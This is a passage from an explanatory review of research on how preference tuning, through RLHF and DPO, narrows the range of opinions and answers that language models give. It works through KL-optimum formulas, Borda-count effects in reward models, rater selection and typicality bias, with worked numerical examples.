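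Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example and found more variety. They labelled what each response compared time to, and neither these labels nor several statistical methods showed that the responses formed two clusters. They also criticised the use of similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as a baseline, because two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about something else, whoever wrote them. This does not explain all of the similarity, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

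Even a strong hivemind effect, where different models give similar answers, would be weak evidence that preference tuning narrows the range of answers. Models could give similar answers because they learned from the same web text, or because one was trained on another's output. Models also differ considerably on values, with the 25 models spread widely across the Inglehart–Welzel map.

### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

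Some of the variety in a base model's answers may come from bad answers, which can go off topic, contradict themselves or continue the question instead of answering it. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that much of the apparent loss of variety after tuning consists of poor answers disappearing and of several views merging into one longer reply.

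Tuning can merge different answers into a single reply, which is easy to miss. Suppose a base model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, while a tuned model explains both sides every time. The tuned model's replies are more alike, but each contains more views, so the model has lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism. To detect such cases, Lake and colleagues had a model label each reply as yes, no, both or neither.

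Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the loss of variety comes only from removing poor answers, using six tasks with answers that a program can check. They compared the loss among all answers with the loss among correct answers. On one coding task, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In mathematics, 57–64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% did. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models had more variety than other models when only high-quality answers were counted.

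No program can check opinions this way, so the corresponding figure for PRISM is unknown. GPT-4.1 mini strongly preferred the finished models' replies, so some of the base model's variety on PRISM was surely worthless.

Neither explanation works for the multiple-choice results. Every option in a Pew question is a legitimate answer, so choosing a less popular one isn't an error, and a one-letter answer can't combine several views. When text-davinci-003 puts 99% of its probability on one option, it leaves out answers that many people give. In written replies, chatbots do seem to merge views, but incompletely. Those that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested covered an average of only 39% of the viewpoints on a question. The study didn't include base models, which might have covered even fewer.

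### Tuned models that are too varied

Narrowing isn't inevitable. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which is the sum of the squared shares. They then divided the model's figure by the human one:

R = chance that two model answers match / chance that two people's answers match

The model is too repetitive if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1. In the imagined survey on inequality, the probability that two respondents agree is 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.375. For the chatbot that picks the minimum wage 99% of the time, the probability that two answers agree is 0.98, so R is 0.98 / 0.375, or about 2.6.

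The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from two American surveys and the World Values Survey, asking each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Three models were too repetitive, with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. These three did worst on the World Values Survey, the only survey of the three that covers many countries. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5 2B, was close to the human level of variety on all three surveys. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than people did, which were the clearest cases of too much variety, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

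The researchers then trained the models on people's survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio came within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could push the ratio away from 1. Qwen 3.5 2B's ratio on an American survey, for example, rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still get people's opinions wrong, for example by reversing a 40/30/20/10 split. But training also brought the models' percentages much closer to people's. This result, like the recovery in Instruct, shows that supervised fine-tuning can widen the range of a model's answers when the examples are varied enough. The study has no true base models, so it can't show how varied the four models' answers were before their developers tuned them.

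### How much is due to preference tuning?

The staged experiments allow a rough estimate of DPO's contribution in two open model families. In Olmo 3, DPO accounts for about 6% of the overall loss of variety in Think and 35% in Instruct. Its share is about 4% in Think and 14% in Instruct on the PRISM prompts, the most relevant to contested values, and about 70% in Instruct on TruthfulQA. In the OLMo 2 test of random choices, DPO accounts for 44% of the increase in error and supervised fine-tuning for 41%.

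Findings from other studies also differ on which training stage reduces diversity most. Karouzos and colleagues cite one study that found the steepest drop during DPO in story writing, and others that attribute the loss to the reward stage in creative tasks or to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning tasks.

These shares depend on the order of the stages, because each stage can only remove variety that the earlier ones left. On PRISM, DPO removed 11% of the base model's variety from Instruct, but that was almost a third of what remained by then. None of the experiments applied preference tuning directly to a base model, so they don't show what it does alone. Both model families also use DPO rather than RLHF. The shares can't be estimated for commercial chatbots, because their developers don't release the intermediate versions.

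Post-training seems to cause most of the measured narrowing, and preference tuning seems to directly cause less than half of it on questions about values, at least in Olmo 3. Its indirect share could be larger, because the example answers came from models that had already been tuned.

Better data may also help supervised fine-tuning more than preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, so with enough representative examples, its answers should approach the variety of those people gave. Preference tuning trains a model to earn high reward, and Skobelev and colleagues note that the model with the highest reward need not match the distribution of human answers, even with unlimited data.

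## Why does the training objective favour majority and compromise answers?

Preference tuning maximises reward minus a KL penalty, and we can calculate exactly which mix of answers achieves that maximum. If there are two answers, the best mix exaggerates the lead of the more popular one. The answer that dominates when there are three or more may be a compromise that most raters like less than another answer.

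### From a share of raters to a probability

Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. Slocum and colleagues proved that the best possible tuned model gives A with a probability proportional to

π_ref(A) × p^(1/β)

where π_ref(A) is A's probability under the starting model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. B's probability is proportional to π_ref(B) × (1 − p)^(1/β). Dividing each quantity by their sum gives the actual probabilities.

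The proof begins with the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A beats B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which happens when this probability equals p. Solving for the gap between the scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

so the gap is the natural logarithm of the raters' odds. If 80% prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is 1.39 points.

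The next step is to find the tuned model that does best with these scores. Let q be the probability that it gives A. The objective is then

q r(A) + (1 − q) r(B) − β [ q ln( q / π_ref(A) ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q) / π_ref(B) ) ]

Raising q slightly gains reward in proportion to the gap, but the penalty grows faster and faster as q moves away from its starting value. At the best q, the gain and the extra penalty are equal:

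r(A) − r(B) = β [ ln( q / (1 − q) ) − ln( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) ]

Replacing the left side with the logarithm of the raters' odds and rearranging gives

q / (1 − q) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β)

The tuned model's odds are therefore the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. This restates the result of Slocum and colleagues. It also holds for DPO, which has the same optimum.

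Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The table shows how often the tuned model gives A when the starting model gives both answers equally often.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
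| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With β = 1, the model gives each answer about as often as raters prefer it. At the usual settings, it gives the answer preferred by a slim majority most of the time, and the answer preferred by a clear majority almost all of the time.

The result extends to more than two answers if a single set of scores can account for all the raters' comparisons. In that case, p is the share of people who like an answer best. In the imagined survey on inequality, 55% of people chose the minimum wage. With β = 0.1, the model gives that answer 99.996% of the time. With β = 0.2, a stronger penalty than usual, it still does so 99.2% of the time, so the chatbot that picks the minimum wage 99% of the time is roughly the objective's optimum.

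The same arithmetic applies to style. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that a person has no strong preference between. If raters prefer one 55% of the time, a model tuned with β = 0.1 will use it 88% of the time.

### When the starting model already leans one way

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a tuned model virtually ignores minority preferences. A small β is one cause. They calculate that β = 0.1 turns a preference of more than 70% into one of more than 99%. But they consider the starting model a more important cause.

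Suppose the starting model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, while 80% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, which should preserve the raters' shares, the tuned model gives A only 31% of the time. If the starting model gives A just 1% of the time, the tuned model gives it 4% of the time. Collapse can therefore eliminate an answer that most raters prefer if the starting model rarely gives it.

A smaller β gives the raters more influence relative to the starting model. If the starting model gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90%, and 55% of raters prefer A, the minority's answer B stays more likely as long as β is above about 0.09. As β falls below that, A overtakes B and soon dominates. With this starting model, no single value of β makes the model match the raters' shares in general, because a larger β keeps it closer to its starting split and a smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference.

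Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided starting models are by sampling pairs of replies from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, one reply was far more probable than the other. The researchers suspect this is due to length, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the text gets longer. The result probably overstates the problem for opinions. Many texts can express the same opinion, and the opinion's probability is the sum of theirs, so a model could strongly favour one reply over another and still be balanced between the views they express.

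Xiao and colleagues show that the distortion remains even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not solve the problem. Stopping the training early reduces the distortion, but the training still moves the chatbot towards a skewed target.

### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the argument general. Their formula covers any two answers and any source of reward, human or automatic:

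ln( tuned probability of A / tuned probability of B ) = ln( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

The logarithm of the odds rises linearly with the reward gap, so each equal increase in the gap multiplies the odds by the same factor. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two answers that start equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

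They conclude that the loss of diversity is "a natural consequence of correctly solving the RL [reinforcement learning] problem". According to the formula, more computing power, cleaner data or a better algorithm would bring the model closer to the collapsed distribution, in which it always gives the same answer, because that distribution has the highest value under the objective.

Preference tuning doesn't restore a view that the earlier stages of training made rare unless raters prefer it. Under the formula, when two answers have equal reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. If raters like two answers equally but the starting model gives one of them 15 times as often, the tuned model will too.

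Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The mathematics supports the second explanation because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, a 51% preference is enough to make the optimal model give the majority's answer every time when there is no penalty.

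However, Slocum and colleagues make a narrower, valid point that the KL penalty uses one setting, β, to control two rewards, one for variety and one for staying close to the starting model. Developers keep β small so that the model can learn what raters want, and this leaves too little reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which sets the two rewards separately.

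### Why a compromise can beat the majority's favourite

With two answers, training favours the one most raters prefer. This can change when there are three or more answers and raters have different values. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", which is information the model doesn't have, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a reward model trained on all the raters' comparisons together ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count.

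Under this rule, each voter ranks all the options and gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. In an example with 100 raters and three answers, 60 raters rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, even though 60% of the raters prefer A to B. A would also beat C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to pick the Condorcet winner, and that reward models trained in the usual way inherit this problem.

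This happens because the Bradley–Terry model scores all answers on one scale, even when the votes don't fit on one. All 100 raters prefer B to C, so B's score should be far above C's. Most prefer A to B, so A's should be higher still. But A beats C only 60% of the time, so A's score should be only slightly above C's. No three scores satisfy all of this, so training finds the ones that fit the votes best.

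*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best fit follows the Borda order. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer must equal its actual average win rate. Here the actual averages are 60% for A, 70% for B (40% against A and 100% against C) and 20% for C. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted average, so the order of the scores must match the order of the averages, which are the Borda points on a different scale. Solving the equations puts B's score about 0.31 above A's, and C's about 1.24 below A's. The reward model then predicts that B would beat A in 58% of comparisons, although A actually beats B in 60%.

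For a chatbot, A could be a reply that argues for a higher minimum wage, C one that argues against it, and B one that sets out both cases. B wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours broad acceptability over depth of support, and mention the classic criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Something similar could happen in the inequality survey. Suppose the 20% who chose education and job training ranked the minimum wage last, and everyone else ranked education and job training second. Job training would then get 220 points and the minimum wage at most 190, even though 55% of respondents ranked the minimum wage first.

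This kind of compromise isn't always fair to minorities, because Borda count uses the order of people's preferences but ignores their strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers slightly prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. But the information may determine whether low-income customers can afford college. If high-income customers make up 80% of the raters and β = 0.1, the result for two answers implies that the chatbot would mention the grant in about one reply in a million.

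Borda count also gives raters a reason to misstate their views. If the 60 raters who favour A claimed to like C better than B, B's total would fall to 80 points and A would win with 120.

### Putting the two steps together

Pooling the raters' comparisons gives B a slightly higher score than A, and optimisation then magnifies the difference. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, a model tuned with β = 0.1 gives B about 95% of the time and A less than 5%, even though A is the first choice of 60% of the raters.

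Setting β to 1 doesn't restore the raters' first choices either. The tuned model then gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, although 60% of raters put A first and nobody put C first. Setting β to 1 is guaranteed to preserve people's shares only if a single set of scores fits all the comparisons, and these raters disagree in a way that no single set can fit.

This could help explain why chatbots' replies often failed to satisfy even the largest group of participants in the Overton benchmark. A model that followed the majority should satisfy that group, while one that favoured an acceptable second choice might fully satisfy nobody. The benchmark did not test this explanation, and hedging for other reasons would produce the same result.

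One answer will win, but which one is less certain, because it depends on which answers the raters compare. If they had compared only A and B, the tuned model would give A 98% of the time instead of giving B 95% of the time. Including C changes the winner even though nobody likes C best. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives another example, with three groups of raters, in which leaving out one pair of answers changes which answer RLHF selects.

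The outcome also depends on how developers process the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win (Copeland's rule), and in the worked case A would beat B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a further result that RLHF follows the majority's preference between two answers if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The theory therefore predicts a compromise under some ways of collecting labels and the majority's favourite under others.

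### How far the formulas describe real training

These results describe the optimum, and real training stops before reaching it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, approximates the formula only when it runs almost to completion on a flexible enough model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that DPO's KL constraint holds at the optimum but doesn't restrain the model on the way there. A model from an unfinished DPO run might therefore give less concentrated answers than the formula predicts, or it might differ from the prediction in some other way.

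The experiments on Olmo 3 suggest that the difference is large, since DPO removed at most about a third of the remaining variety on the PRISM prompts. That figure measures the similarity of whole replies, so it doesn't test the formula directly, but the effect is far smaller than the predicted million to one. The near-certain answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 look more like the prediction, though preference tuning may not be their only cause.

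We also can't predict from β alone how concentrated a model will be. The table of percentages assumes that the reward model's scores equal the logarithms of the raters' odds. If the scores were all ten times too small, β = 0.1 would preserve the raters' shares exactly. Xiao and colleagues point out that real reward models often overfit their training comparisons, and that β may then partly correct the scale of the scores.

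Some training uses no KL penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped it to help the models learn. On tasks that a program can check, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the objective then gives the same score to a model that always gives one correct answer and a model that gives all of them equally often, so which one results depends on how training unfolds. Rewards based on human preferences are rarely equal, so without a penalty the optimal model gives the top-scoring answer every time.

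Siththaranjan and colleagues' Borda result also relies on idealised conditions: unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Real raters see only a few replies to each prompt, so the reward model has to extrapolate from other prompts to score the rest. Its score for a reply on gun control may depend largely on comparisons of recipes and cover letters, in which raters rewarded clarity or politeness.

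Real training data also mixes different goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of this with a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by how helpful the replies were and half by how harmless. They tested reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both. The goal behind each comparison acts as hidden context, just as a rater's identity does. A chatbot's answer to a political question may therefore be partly a compromise between goals unrelated to politics.

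### When amplification is useful

Raters also make mistakes, and amplifying the majority preference helps to correct for them. Suppose every rater would agree on reflection that A is better, but each picks the wrong answer 20% of the time through haste or inattention. They would choose A 80% of the time, and a model that gave A 99.9999% of the time would be doing what everybody wanted. If instead 20% of people firmly believe that B is better, the data would look the same, but that model would almost never give the answer those people prefer.

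Both kinds of disagreement occur in practice. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise. Pooling works well for such noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the variation in raters' judgments is random and has the same distribution for every answer, the learned scores rank answers by how much people value them on average.

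Errors that raters share don't cancel out in this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows that a systematic shift in raters' judgments can remain after pooling, enter the reward model and change the tuned model's odds of giving one answer over another, though nobody has measured how large this effect is in real systems. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the learned reward but doesn't create it. Raters' preference for familiar-sounding text, known as typicality bias, would affect the tuned model through the same formula as their political opinions.

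Whether a developer should average out raters' disagreements depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) warns against treating raters' judgments as noise when the aim is to track a population's preferences, and recommends separate procedures for different aspects of an answer. For example, a developer could average judgments about whether a reply is accurate but preserve disagreement about whether a policy is fair. The usual method combines both kinds of judgment into one score and amplifies them with the same β.

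## How do the raters and the answers they compare shape the result?

Preference tuning exaggerates small leads in the raters' choices, but a view can also lose out earlier, while developers are collecting those choices. The result depends on who the raters are, which answers they compare, how much they like familiar-sounding text, and which models are used in their place. The best causal evidence is about which answers they compare. If no reply to a prompt expresses a traditional view, raters can't choose one that does, however many of them hold that view.

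### Who the raters are

Anthropic's HH, named for "helpful" and "harmless", is one of the best-known public sets of human comparisons. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare it with PRISM, the collection of conversations about values and disputed topics, and with their own dataset, Community Alignment.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
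|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US and UK (473 people) | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India (2,215 people) |

In HH, 28 of the 115 raters made most of the comparisons, an average of more than 3,000 each. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors. With so few people, one rater's habits can affect a noticeable part of the data.

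Having one rater per prompt causes a different problem. The formula for the tuned model's answers depends on the share of raters who prefer each answer, but one rater's choice isn't enough to measure that share, so the reward model has to estimate it from other people's choices on other prompts. It also can't distinguish raters who disagree about values from raters who saw different questions.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries and recorded details such as their age, religion and education. Participants chose their own subjects, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversies. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

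Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities are in a chatbot. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about how important it is for a chatbot to reflect their own values, and the average rating was 54. Some people evidently don't want a chatbot that shares their outlook, so raters recruited from a group won't necessarily prefer answers that express that group's opinions.

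Community Alignment shows how hard it is to recruit a representative group even with money and effort. The vendor paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. About 77% of the American raters had completed post-secondary education, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. In the American sample, 33% leaned left and 17% leaned right. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Every rater had to know some English, because the instructions were in English. The researchers later selected balanced subsets, but those don't correct for education or politics.

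### Does it matter who rates?

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate a few people choosing a chatbot for everyone. They repeatedly drew a small group of Americans or Britons, found the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how much other people liked it. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. Groups made up only of men tended to pick models that left everyone else worse off.

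When 100 white Americans chose the model, the US sample as a whole did at least as well as when a representative 100 chose, but people who weren't white did worse, so the total again hid a difference between groups. No choice could please everyone, because Americans preferred even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others.

Rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, for example. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so a shift like this may partly be noise. The simulation also concerns a choice among finished chatbots, so it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot is trained on different people's ratings.

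In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on different people's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated replies to prompts about gender on five-point scales. A model without safety training had written the replies, so some were offensive. Raters disagreed about 85% of the replies. Men judged the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives judged them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants judged them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

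The researchers then used DPO to tune seven small and medium-sized models separately on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups being compared. GPT-4o mini scored the results. Models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3 percentage points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', as did models tuned on white participants' ratings compared with those tuned on Black participants'.

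This is experimental evidence that the choice of raters changes a model. Conservatives and Black participants gave the replies higher marks, so their ratings may have steered the models less firmly away from cold replies. The last result therefore doesn't show that these groups care less about emotional awareness. GPT-4o mini also applied a single standard to every model, and nobody asked the groups whether they preferred the models tuned on their own ratings.

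Raters within the same group often disagreed. On toxicity, agreement within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model tuned on "women's preferences" therefore averages over much disagreement among women.

How the researchers handled disagreement made more difference than whose ratings they used. For each way of processing the same ratings, the table shows how much toxicity fell compared with the untuned models.

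| What the researchers kept | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, compared with 0.035 between women's and men's ratings. Part of the effect may come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement discards the 85% of replies that raters disagreed on. But averaging leaves one rating per reply, as majority voting does, and still worked much better, so the amount of data can't easily explain that difference. When one rater in three finds a reply offensive, an average keeps some trace of that rating, which a majority vote discards.

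Developers often make this choice without considering how it affects representation. The experiment measured toxicity and emotional awareness, so it doesn't show whether keeping every rating would preserve minority opinions on subjects such as taxation or religion.

### The answers raters never see

Raters choose among replies that models have written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model produces only secular condolences, raters can choose between those but can't express a preference for a religious one.

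If 40% of raters would choose the religious reply but see only secular ones, their comparisons don't record that preference. The reward model's score for the religious reply is then only a guess based on unrelated comparisons.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers first surveyed 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were ordinary, such as "Who were the Normans?" or a request for help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language, each with four replies. One was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers had picked the other three to represent two opposite values and a balance between them.

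About 70% of the prompts covered one of the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. A reply scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or stressed survival values such as economic security. A person's score on each dimension was the average score of the replies they chose. In every country, people's scores varied widely around the middle.

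The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, and collected 20 written replies to each. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was more or less secular, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced one. It agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. In English, almost every model's average fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map. The slant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

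The English replies matched only 41% of human preferences. This is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% had preferred replies that were, on average, either more traditional or more focused on survival than every model's.

That figure probably exaggerates the difference, because each person's position is based on few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts a participant saw concerned the two dimensions, and the researchers left out every choice of Llama's default reply, which made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. A typical American's position therefore depends on only five or six choices, while each model's is an average over dozens of prompts, so chance alone would scatter the people more widely than the models.

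The popularity of the default reply matters too. Americans choosing at random would have picked it 25% of the time. The researchers had a good reason to exclude it. It usually expressed the same values as one of the other replies, so including it would have counted those values twice. But its popularity means that many people are content with the usual answer to an everyday request, perhaps because of its style. When the researchers put the default replies back in, scores shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial minority in every country remained on the survival side.

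Most of the variation was within countries. The two dimensions did not explain differences between countries the way they do in the World Values Survey, perhaps because these prompts asked for things like travel tips and wedding toasts. A country's position on these dimensions may therefore be a poor guide to what its people want from a chatbot in ordinary use.

The result most relevant to training is that a model's replies to the same prompt differ little. Developers usually collect replies for raters by sampling, or running a model several times and letting chance vary the wording. They seldom show raters more than four. Averaged over the 21 models, a set of four sampled replies included at least one traditional reply 15% of the time and at least one survival reply 30% of the time. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional reply, 15% would correspond to about one traditional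 reply in 25. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because it varied the words more than the values.

### A test with more varied answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues next tested whether this lack of variety prevents a model from learning a preference. They prepared three sets of candidate replies to the opening prompts from PRISM. The first set was sampled from Llama 3.3 70B, and the second was PRISM's original replies from 21 models. For the third, they asked Llama for four replies at once with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

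They call this third method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o's four sampled replies all began "Of course!" and mostly asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one reply suggested spending just five minutes on the task, while another said that life isn't all about productivity. The instruction didn't mention traditional or survival values, but over the 60 everyday prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%.

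GPT-4o then acted as a rater with one consistent preference, such as always choosing the most traditional reply. The researchers trained two Llama models on its choices, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means the trained model expresses the value no more strongly than before. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

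| Value that the judge preferred | Replies sampled from one model | Replies sampled from 21 models | Four diverse replies from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

A judge that always favoured tradition taught the model almost nothing when choosing among ordinary sampled replies. Drawing the replies from 21 models barely helped, because the models shared the same slant. Using one model with a different instruction worked far better, so Llama could already write traditional replies but rarely did so by default. Secular-rational values also became easier to teach, although models already favoured them, because a judge's preference for secular replies shows up in the data only when there is a traditional reply to reject.

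This is the strongest causal evidence about how preference data narrows a model. The researchers changed the candidate replies but kept the prompts, the judge and the training methods the same, and the effect was large. The varied replies gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, model and training method. The exception was the smaller Llama model when they tried to move it towards survival values using ten examples in the prompt instead of training.

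"Could not learn" slightly overstates the other results, since some win rates with ordinary replies reached 60% or a little more. The experiment also used a model as the rater, and each training run taught one value as though everybody shared it. It shows that a model can learn a preference when the candidate replies vary, but it does not show that a model trained on a divided population would express everyone's views. The usual training objective would still amplify whichever preference was more common.

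Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment with the same kind of instruction. Raters saw three deliberately varied replies and one default reply in the first turn of each conversation, and four varied replies in later turns. The researchers told raters to follow their own opinions and not to guess what the company wanted. But they ​told the model that drafted the pre-written prompts to avoid politics and human rights, among other subjects, so disagreement about those subjects appears only where raters raised them.

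### Raters' taste for familiar text

Even when the candidate answers are varied and the raters are representative, the raters may prefer the answer that sounds most familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology that people like things they have seen before and find text more believable when it is easy to process.

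They tested for it with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, supplied a measure of how typical each reply was, namely the average logarithm of the probability of its tokens. The researchers then fitted the formula

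reward = true quality + α × ln π_ref(answer) + noise

where π_ref is the starting model's probability and α measures the strength of the bias. If raters didn't care about typicality, α would be 0. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a margin of 0.07. Among equally correct replies, raters found the more predictable one more helpful.

Putting this reward into the formula for the best tuned model gives

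tuned probability ∝ π_ref(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The extra power comes from the bias, since dividing α × ln π_ref by β and taking the exponential gives π_ref^(α/β). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 5.7 = 6.7. If the starting model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, and the tuned model gives the first answer 94% of the time.

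That number is only an illustration and fits very short answers best. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, whose logarithm is the sum of those log-probabilities. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer. The exponent is then about 1.06, and the 60% barely changes. The bias could still matter over many rounds of training or for short answers, but the measured α doesn't by itself imply a dramatic collapse.

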